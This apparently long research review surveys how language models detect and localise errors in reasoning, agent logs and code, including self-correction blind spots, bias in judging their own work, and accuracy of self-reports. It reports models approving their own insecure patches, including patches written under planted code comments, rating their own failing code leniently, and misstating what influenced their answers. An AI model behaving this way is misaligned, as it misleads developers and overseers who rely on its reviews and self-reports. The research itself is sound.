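Some collections, such as ProcessBench, rely on human readers. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first error in 2,221 of them and found none in the other 1,179. The usual score is F1 = 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies the first wrong step and b is the share of error-free solutions that it labels as error-free. A model that labels every solution as error-free has a b of 100% but an a of zero, so its F1 is zero.

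Researchers can also insert an error into correct reasoning, so they know where it is without labelling, although an inserted error may not resemble the ones models make. To study agents, they collect logs of failed runs and ask people to mark the step that caused the failure.

### From 2023 to 2026

In early tests, language models were poor at finding reasoning errors. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. People without special training labelled the solutions for four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly on the first error. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right verdict on 52.9% of the solutions when it judged one step at a time and 39.8% when it read the whole solution at once. Judging each step separately gives a model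 more chances to report an error, and the models also reported errors in more of the sound solutions this way.

Tyen and colleagues then tested repair separately. They cut PaLM 2's solution just before the labelled mistake, had the model write a different version of that step, and let it continue to a new answer. Depending on the task, this fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, while cutting at a random step fixed between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location clearly helped, but on every task most wrong answers stayed wrong. The method also deletes the mistake and everything built on it instead of telling the model where the mistake is, which gives the model more help than a hint would.

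*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still failed to find errors even when they could see a correct solution. Some newer models do much better on school mathematics. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench. Reading each solution once, DeepSeek-V3.2 identified the exact first error in 80.7% of the flawed solutions and found no error in 79.3% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-32B, an older and smaller model, scored 45.9% and 98.5%. These solutions are different from the ones used in 2023, so the scores do not measure progress exactly.

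Finding the first error is still harder than judging whether each step is correct. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and recognising a wrong step is easier than working out which earlier step caused it.

### Are strong models' errors deeper?

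Li's study of detection, localisation and correction used 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Each model received its own wrong solutions and tried to correct them. In a separate test, each model first picked out one step as wrong and then received that step as a hint.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
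| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the *accuracy-correction paradox*. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more calculation mistakes, which they can fix on a second look.

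The evidence for this explanation is weak. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and with three more corrections it would have matched GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other models' rates. Li's breakdown of error types doesn't fit the explanation well either. Misreadings and faulty logic made up 63% of Claude 3 Haiku's errors and 38% of GPT-3.5's, yet Haiku corrected slightly more. The self-assigned labels are also doubtful, because DeepSeek-Chat's published shares of 44%, 33% and 22% cannot come from 30 errors, though they would fit nine errors split into groups of four, three and two.

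A simpler explanation is selection. A weak model gets many problems wrong that it would solve on another try, and a second attempt fixes some of them. A strong model has already solved most of those, so its remaining failures include a larger share of problems that it gets wrong every time. Because Li didn't check the answer key, some of these failures may also be right answers marked wrong, which a model cannot correct. Both effects would produce the paradox even if strong and weak models made the same kinds of mistakes.

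The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. In Stav and colleagues' satisfiability experiments, the most accurate model corrected all of its errors. Li also tested old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the errors current models make.

Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from five to eight. Wrong hints could plausibly explain why the other two did worse, since a model that flags a correct step may rewrite it and leave the real error in place. Li does not report how often the hints were right, so the result is compatible with the 2023 finding that giving models the true location of an error helps.

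### Knowing the right answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the correct final answer helps models find errors in 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, and no one inserted errors. Physicists labelled the first false step in most of the solutions, two language models debated the labels for all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Eight models then checked the solutions with and without the correct answer.

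When the models were given the correct answer, their average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. The share of flawed solutions in which the models identified the exact step that went wrong rose less, from 26.1% to 37.9%. Much of the gain in detection did not require checking the physics, because a rule that flags any solution whose final answer differs from the key would score 88.8% without locating any errors.

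The results by type of solution support this reading. Among the 83 solutions with wrong answers, the share that models flagged rose by about 30 percentage points with the key. Among the 24 that reached the right answer despite a false step, the share fell by about 8 points, which could be due to chance. The key also made models more likely to point to a step after the first error, which they did in 34.7% of flawed solutions, up from 20.9%.

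Imperfect labels account for some of the low scores. When the physicists and the language models both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. On 19 solutions where both agreed with the final label, the eight models found the faulty step 38% of the time without the key and 63% with it.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the models false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of flawed solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. Without a key, models had identified the exact faulty step in 177 cases. With the false key, they accepted the solution as sound in 98 of those cases. Stronger models were also affected. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without a key and 19% with the false one.

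When a false answer key contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags named a step inside the derivation rather than the final answer. The models blamed sound reasoning for an error in the key, which is the opposite of blaming a typo in the problem for faulty reasoning. This can also happen without a planted key, since official answers are sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

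### Where an error begins and where it shows

If an error becomes visible only after other steps have built on it, a checker is likely to flag one of those later steps instead. Wang and colleagues describe a solution about a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells and look medically reasonable. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A checker that read the steps in order flagged step 5, but step 2 was labelled as the first error.

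Wang and colleagues define two tests for each step i. Let I_i equal 1 if the step follows from the question and the steps before it, and let O_i equal 1 if it gives a valid basis for the next step. An ordinary forward checker stops at the first step where I_i = 0. Their method can also stop where I_i = 1 but O_i = 0, meaning that the step looks acceptable but the next one doesn't follow from it. They prove that their method never stops later than the forward checker, simply because it has an extra condition for stopping. An earlier stop is not necessarily at the origin of the error, so the method also lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency before choosing among them.

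On 450 medical solutions, half with an inserted error, this method helped Qwen2.5-32B find the first error in 40.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 27.6% for a forward checker. But it also accepted fewer of the correct solutions, 71.1% compared with 81.8%, so some of the gain may come from a greater tendency to report errors. On number puzzles of increasing depth, both methods scored above 98% at the shallowest level. At the deepest, the forward checker scored 46.6% and the new method 56.5%. This decline has at least two possible causes, since deeper puzzles leave more room for an error to spread and also have more steps to choose from.

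The delay between an error and its first visible effect could lead a model to suspect the question. In the misread rectangle problem, the contradiction shows only that the question, the model's reading of "perimeter" or its arithmetic is wrong. The arithmetic is correct, so a model that still takes its reading for granted has only the question left to doubt.

Wang and colleagues did not study whether models blame the question, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by varying the number of steps between a misreading and the contradiction it causes, then counting how often models wrongly call the problem flawed. If they did not do so more often as the number of steps increased, the explanation would be much less plausible.

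### Right answers after uncorrected errors

All these tests locate errors in the written text, but a written error doesn't always determine the answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the traces of three smaller DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B. Each model then continued its trace and wrote a final answer. In one example, the trace arrived at $20, but the model gave the correct final answer of $18.

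On grade-school problems, the DeepSeek models left an error uncorrected in the trace but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of runs. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of runs. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of runs and gave the right answer despite an uncorrected error in another 20.1%.

This pattern could arise because the model memorized a public test, or because it ignores its trace and solves the problem afresh. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern when they used new, unpublished problems, when they hid the question during the final answer, and when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". These results are evidence against the simplest versions of both explanations. But the model could still be recomputing the result from correct facts that remain in the trace, which would produce the right answer without identifying the inserted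 error.

The models' activations offer some evidence that they have some form of error detection. Phan and colleagues averaged the activations over recovered runs and subtracted the average for ordinary correct runs. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting the vector made it worse.

Recovery was much rarer when the errors were the models' own. Phan and colleagues give a rate of at most 1.9%, but this is a share of all runs, most of which had no error to recover from. Their figures imply that the final answer was right in between 0% and 11% of the runs whose trace ended in a wrong result. A likely reason for the gap is that these models can easily add 3 and 4, so they would not normally make the inserted error, whereas a model that misreads a question or cannot do a calculation still has that weakness when it writes the final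 answer.

Solutions from stronger models can contain naturally occurring errors and still reach the right answer. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics set, 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers contained a false step. Most of these errors lay in abandoned approaches, side remarks or calculations that didn't affect the result, and only two undermined the argument for the answer.

A mistake in a trace may not have caused the final answer, and the model may have corrected it without showing the correction. Similarly, an arithmetic slip may have nothing to do with the model's later complaint about the question.

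### Assigning blame in agent logs

When a run with several agents fails, finding the error means identifying both the agent that made it and the step where it happened. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failure logs from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, marking in each one the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled those cases by discussion.

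GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy, and best at naming the step when it read one step at a time, with 14.2% accuracy. With the whole log, it named the right step 8.7% of the time on average, below the 11.6% expected from random guessing.

By October 2026, the best figures were much higher. *DeFA* maps which steps use information from earlier ones and traces the failure back through that map. With the model GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the same logs and the right step in 52.7%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports leading accuracy in identifying the step on these logs, so it is unclear which method is ahead.

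Most of the progress in finding the faulty step comes from better methods rather than better models. When GLM-5.2 and two other 2026 models simply read the whole log, they identified the faulty step 14.7% to 17.9% of the time. About another 30% of their answers were off by exactly one step, which could reflect miscounting as easily as poor judgement.

The same three models scored about 70% on Who&When Pro, a larger collection. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives clean labels, but Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that inserted errors can be recognisable from their wording. In two of the collection's agent systems, a simple classifier that read each step on its own found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors.

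In a different collection with both kinds of failure, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. High scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence that a model can trace a natural failure to its source. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' medical results.

These logs also can't be used to test whether models blame outside causes too often or too rarely. Zhang and colleagues' experts had to name a responsible agent in every case, even though they sometimes had to visit websites to work out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. A judge that blames the website is therefore always scored as wrong.

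### Checking steps as the model writes them

A program can also check steps while the model is still writing, before many later steps depend on them. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, extracted equations from a model's text and tested them numerically with algebra software. When an equation failed, the system deleted everything after it, added a sentence that marked the line as incorrect and gave the mismatched values but not the right result, and let the model continue.

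On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Google's Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a smaller Qwen model. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. The gains came from answers in which the checker found an error, where accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points. This supports the 2023 finding that models can use the exact location of an error, but it also shows that locating the error is often not enough to correct the answer. For the larger Qwen model, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it solved on some attempts but not others.

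The benefit depends heavily on the kind of problem. Su and Su (2026), in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, applied an exact arithmetic checker to ProcessBench. The checker did not handle variables, units or approximations, so it could evaluate only 2,217 of 91,940 candidate expressions. It found 122 false equations. A false equation fell on the first wrong step in just 27 of the 2,221 flawed solutions, so even perfect use of this checker's results could locate at most 1.22% of first errors.

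A false equation can also be harmless. In a proof by contradiction, for example, the writer states something false to reject it. Su and Su therefore had a language model filter the alerts, keeping only equations that the solution actually asserted. In a trial on 200 grade-school problems, unfiltered alerts fixed five wrong answers and spoiled three correct ones. Filtered alerts fixed one and spoiled none, and a plain request to review the work fixed two and spoiled one. The final scores therefore differed by at most one question.

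Neither checker compares the solution with the question, so both would miss the error in the misread rectangle, where every equation is true.

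## Whether models judge their own errors as they judge others'

A model that finds a mistake in a solution it is given may still miss the same mistake in its own work. Comparing how often it catches its own errors and other people's doesn't show whether authorship matters, because its own errors are ones it was prone to make and may be harder for it to spot in anyone's work. Researchers therefore present the same error, word for word, and change only who appears to have made it.

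### One error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled with its speaker. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same wrong statement under either the user's label or the model's. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 equals. In the *external* condition, the user's message also includes "The answer is 3" after the question. In the *internal* condition, the user's message contains only the question, and Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user at some length, but in the internal condition it ends the reply without adding anything.

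Tsui used three sets of errors. One has 286 trivial questions like this one. Another has 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error that led to a wrong answer. The last has 448 mathematics solutions with genuine errors by language models, though not necessarily by the models under test. In each condition, accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. Tsui then calculates:

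blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80 of 100 flawed solutions when the error is the user's, but on only 20 of 100 when the error is its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A much weaker model that gets 8 and 2 right also has a blind spot of 75%, because the score measures the relative gap between the two conditions, not how many errors the model corrects. The score is zero when accuracy is equal and negative when the model does better on its own errors.

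Across 14 open models that don't write long reasoning traces, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| | Trivial questions | GSM8K, inserted errors | Mathematics, genuine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
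| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Few commercial models let outsiders write the start of a reply, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's gap was widest on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but 42.7% of its own. Its success with the user's errors shows that a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

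However, the two conditions differ in more than whose error it is. The model is expected to respond to a user's wrong statement, but it can stop when its own reply already contains an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's label from that of the error's position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

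The blind spot is also a poor guide to how often models miss errors in everyday use. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even this minimum may be too high, because the models might have solved some of these problems on any second try. The low figures fit Phan and colleagues' finding that models recover from inserted errors much more often than from their own.

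### "Wait" and the training data

Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to roughly 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. "Wait" contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes. However, every item in the test contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer (the harm rate). If every initial answer is wrong and each question has only two options, a model that always switches its answer will score 100%.

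Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant, which mostly show polished answers. In five public collections of these examples, the median example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median trace contained 30 and 170 of them. But reasoning traces are also much longer and would contain more of almost any common word, so the counts alone are weak evidence for Tsui's explanation.

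A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, over 98% of them on subjects other than mathematics, and its average blind spot fell by 76%. On the GSM8K errors, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was its own but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was the user's. The blind spot on these problems dropped from 97% to 35%, partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors. It would have dropped to 44% if that accuracy had held steady, so most of the change came from the model correcting more of its own errors. Training on corrections can therefore reduce the blind spot, but it's harder to establish that a lack of corrections caused it, since the traces also taught the model a different way of working through problems.

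Tsui then examined the activations of two small models. Subtracting the average activations for a user's error from those for the model's own error gives a direction that represents the change of speaker. When Tsui shifted Llama's activations along this direction, towards the user's side, its accuracy on its own GSM8K errors rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work differently, perhaps because the word often comes before a second thought in ordinary text. Phan and colleagues similarly found that the vector that improved error detection in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was most strongly associated with the word "Wait".

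### Replications and reasoning models

The blind spot nearly disappears in models trained to write long reasoning traces. Tsui compared Llama-3.3-70B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The original had a blind spot of 69% on the GSM8K errors. The reasoning version got 91.6% right when the error was its own and 88.9% when it was the user's, a blind spot of −3%.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with nine models in a different format. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's private reasoning and kept the tasks where the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note from the system's memory. A fixed language model judged whether each reply explicitly rejected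 the claim.

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside sources significantly increased how often the model rejected the false claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected a false claim about the order of five items when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it 93% of the time when a user repeated it. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate on arithmetic rose from 53% to 93%. Each figure comes from 30 or fewer tasks, chosen because the model had already failed to correct the claim, so the figures don't estimate how common the problem is.

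Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried repeating it within the model's own reasoning. This added only about 7 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Putting brackets or a neutral tag around the claim raised the rejection rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, and presenting it as a memory note raised it to 70%. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, without changing the speaker, therefore accounts for almost half of the increase.

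The models often reached the correct answer without mentioning the false claim, so how often they explicitly rejected it doesn't show how often they were right. Changing the claim's source made no significant difference to their final answers. In a separate test, the source had a much larger effect. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted an inserted wrong value about 83% of the time when the value appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source, such as a memory note. A single instruction to treat the note as true raised the rate from 3.3% to 70%.

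For reasoning models, Chen and colleagues' results mostly agree with Tsui's. DeepSeek-R1 rejected every false claim wherever it appeared. gpt-oss-20b rejected 77% of the false claims in its own reasoning and didn't do significantly better when they appeared elsewhere. Qwen3-30B was an exception, as its rejection rate rose from 53% to 83% with the memory note, but not with the other sources. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

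Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) qualify the "Wait" result in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*. They took reasoning models' own failed attempts at competition mathematics, cut each attempt off at various points, added a word or an instruction, and let the model continue. Adding "wait" inside the model's text worked about as well as adding "turtle", and neither did much better than adding nothing. The same text had a much larger effect when it came as a new message from the user.

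The two studies are compatible. Tsui used models that seldom reconsider, and mostly gave them errors they could easily recognise. Jeon and colleagues used models that often write "wait" without prompting, and tested them on problems they had got wrong. Jeon and colleagues then trained a small program to choose where to cut, and the system raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six tests. The system inserted the message "Resolve this concisely", and each attempt had a fixed length limit, so some of the gain may have come from models finishing attempts that would otherwise have run out of space.

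*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also found that models respond to signals they rarely generate themselves. Inserting statements of low confidence steered four open models away from wrong paths. The study concludes that the models' main failure is not noticing errors as they write. That wasn't their only failure, because they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even after the researchers had located the error.

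### Rating code the model has just written

Programmers increasingly ask a model to write a change to their software, known as a patch, and then ask the same model whether it is correct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layout of the conversation affects the verdict. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. They gave each rating in a fresh conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message, in answer to a follow-up question after writing the patch, or in the same reply as the patch.

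In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working patch of its own above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings of failing patches rose the most, which is a particular problem for anyone who relies on the rating to catch bad code.

Khullar and colleagues found a similar effect in code review. They planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve those patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating the risk of such patches did not consistently reduce the bias.

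The effect is strongest when the model really did write the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it ranked 99% of pairs correctly, even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. GPT-5 had also judged those patches well in a fresh conversation. The bias appeared when a model rated a patch that it had written and that the conversation showed in its own turn.

Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own work, but they did not identify the mechanism. One plausible explanation is that a model's patch reflects its reading of the issue, and a model that rates its patch directly afterwards in the same conversation starts from that reading. Another model's patch is more likely to contain choices that the rater would not have made, and each of those is a reason to look again.

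This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. A stored collection of patches is convenient for testing a reviewing model, but other models or people usually wrote them. A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4 this way would see 99% and might let it approve its own patches above a certain rating. When the model then rated patches it had just written, more bad code could pass than the developer expected from the test. Copying the patch into a new conversation before asking for a rating avoids this particular bias. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends fresh sessions for reviewing a model's output more generally, on the hypothesis that they avoid the blind spot, but it does not measure the blind spot directly.

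Telling a model who wrote the code had much less effect than the layout did. When Khullar and colleagues labelled the same insecure patches as either the model's own or another model's, average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale.

By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels affect models' ratings. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Selections labelled "your own" averaged 4.9 and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections once the analysis controlled for quality and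 each judge's strictness.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A gap of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point scale. Labels probably have a small effect in both cases. The effect may be easier to see in matters of taste, where no test can show that a rating is too generous.

### What models say about causes

In psychology, *self-serving bias* is people's tendency to credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for it with a questionnaire. Each model read that it had failed at a management task and rated, from 1 to 7, how much internal factors explained its performance. In a separate conversation, it read that it had succeeded at the task and answered the same question.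 The score is the rating after success minus the rating after failure, divided by the larger of the two. A model that answers 5 after success and 2 after failure scores 3/5, or 0.6. GPT-4o averaged 0.59.

This is weak evidence about how models behave when they fail. GPT-4o hadn't attempted any of the tasks, so there was no real cause to compare its answers with. People's accounts of success and failure often follow the self-serving pattern, and a model trained on human writing can reproduce it in a made-up story without making excuses for its real errors. The rating also doesn't show which outside factor the model would blame, if any. When models in Lee's study explained guesses they had actually made, they almost never blamed the setup.

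A better test compares a model's stated reason with what actually affected its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Did the Model Use That?*, using short factual questions that included a suggested answer from the user. Each model answered, then stated on a final line what it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then removed the suggestion and sampled four more answers to the same question. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present but at most once in the four samples without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had never adopted it. They excluded the cases in between.

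Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions it acknowledged and the share of non-influential ones it left out. A model that guesses, or always says "none", scores 50%. Eleven leading models scored between 50% and 66%. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was (71 + 35)/2, or 53%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, acknowledging 55% of the influential suggestions and wrongly crediting 23% of the others.

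Zhou and colleagues trained open models on their own responses, with only the final line replaced by the correct statement. Balanced accuracy for four models rose from between 49% and 80% to between 85% and 90%. But a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 76% and 89%. Cases where the answer matches are harder, because the model might have given that answer anyway. On these, one small Qwen model improved from 49% to 77%, so it had learned more than the simple rule.

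The improvement was also narrow in some ways. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen model to acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its reasoning, it did so with 74% balanced accuracy in the reasoning, but the accuracy of its final statement stayed at 50%. Training on users' suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, from 72% to 53%. Training on four kinds of information fixed that and partly carried over to new kinds, but it hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

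Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained models observe their own reasoning. A model could learn to predict when a suggestion would sway it from cues such as how obscure the question is, much as an outside observer could. An accurate prediction is still useful to a user who wants to know whether an answer is independent of the suggestion. Researchers could also use the method to test blame directly, by correcting a typo that a model blames for its failure and checking whether the failure goes away.

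### Leniency, consistency and access

At least three explanations could account for these results, and they make different predictions about blame.

Models may be lenient towards work they take to be their own, but this leniency is too weak to explain a blind spot of 64.5%. If it were strong, telling a model "you wrote this" should be enough to soften its judgement. Such labels made little difference in Khullar and colleagues' code reviews, and they moved the average by less than half a point in Chae and colleagues' ratings. Leniency also makes it hard to explain the effect of Chen and colleagues' brackets, which prompted more corrections without indicating who made the claim.

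Alternatively, models may tend to continue a text in a way that agrees with what it already contains. In most writing, the sentences after a stated answer support it. This tendency would explain why an error survives as long as the model keeps writing the same reply, and why "Wait", a new message or training on corrections can help. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) formalizes a related idea by representing how an error spreads through the rest of the text as a product of matrices, each describing how a small change at one step alters the next.

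One finding about code is hard to explain by consistency alone. In the follow-up format, GPT-5 still showed the bias even though it gave its rating in a new reply, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same patches well from the same position. Consistency could still explain this if models tend to agree more strongly with text they would likely have written, but none of these experiments tested that additional assumption.

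A model may also lack access to the causes of its answers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition suggested. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that models left out suggestions that had swayed them and credited others that hadn't. But it doesn't explain the failures Tsui found on trivial questions, because a model doesn't need to know why it wrote "1 + 1 = 3" to correct it.

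On this evidence, consistency best explains why models leave errors standing, and lack of access best explains why they give wrong accounts of a cause. To find out whether leniency, consistency or lack of access leads models to blame the setup, researchers could present the misread rectangle solution in several ways and count how often the model says that the question contains a typo. If leniency is the cause, complaints should be more common whenever a label says the solution is the model's own, even in a fresh conversation. If consistency is the cause, they should be more common when the model continues from its own misreading, whatever the label. If lack of access is the only cause, they should be about equally common in every version. Tsui scored only whether models corrected the error, as did Chen and colleagues, and Khullar and colleagues collected ratings and approvals, so none of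 them counted complaints about the question.

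## Flawed problems: noticing the flaw and saying so

A model is sometimes right to say that a question is flawed. Researchers can test whether it does so when it should by giving it sound and flawed versions of the same problem, as long as they can prove that the flawed version is flawed.

Yang and Wang's mechanics test of October 2026 meets this condition. Its 30 pairs cover five kinds of flaw, six pairs each. In one kind, a beam carries a load heavy enough to collapse it, and in another, a turbine disk spins fast enough to burst. Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent numerical methods, which had to agree to one part in a million. For three of the five kinds, they also used an earthquake-engineering simulator to confirm that every flawed version was physically impossible.

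The prompt told the models to work without tools and did not warn them that a problem might be flawed. A grading program counted a reply as a rejection if its final status was "cannot solve" rather than "solved", or if an answer was missing, regardless of the reason the model gave.

### A beam and a gauge

One pair of problems describes a beam 7.8 metres long, lying on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The heavier of two loads stands near the right end, so that side sinks and the left end tips up. An engineer can calculate from the loads and the stiffness of the beam and bed that the left end rises 3.49 millimetres. In the sound version, a gauge at the left end shows this rise. The flawed version is the same except that the gauge shows a drop of 2.84 millimetres, which is impossible for a beam with these loads on this bed.

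Yang and Wang quote four replies to the flawed version:

- OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra calculated a rise of about 3.49 millimetres, wrote that this contradicted the gauge, and reported "cannot solve".
- Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also wrote that the gauge was inconsistent with the rest of the problem. It then ignored the gauge, gave the correct answers for a beam with a raised left end, and reported "solved".
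- Anthropic's Sonnet 5 observed that a raised end would show zero or upward movement. It concluded that the gauge "directly confirms" that the end stayed down, and reported "solved".
- Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 took the gauge reading as the true movement of the beam, built its answer on it, and reported "solved".

Only the first reply counts as a rejection, although Fable 5.1 noticed the same contradiction. Sonnet 5 made the right check but drew the wrong conclusion, and Haiku 4.5 made no check. To tell such cases apart, Yang and Wang had two AI models classify the misses without being told which model had written them, and a third model settled disagreements. The first two usually agreed, but no human expert checked their work, and all three were among the 14 models tested. The rejection counts don't depend on these classifications.

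### Results for 14 models

The table gives each model's results out of 30. A reply can state the flaw without rejecting the problem, as Fable 5.1's did.

| Model | Sound versions solved | Flawed versions rejected | Flaw stated in the reply | Sound versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
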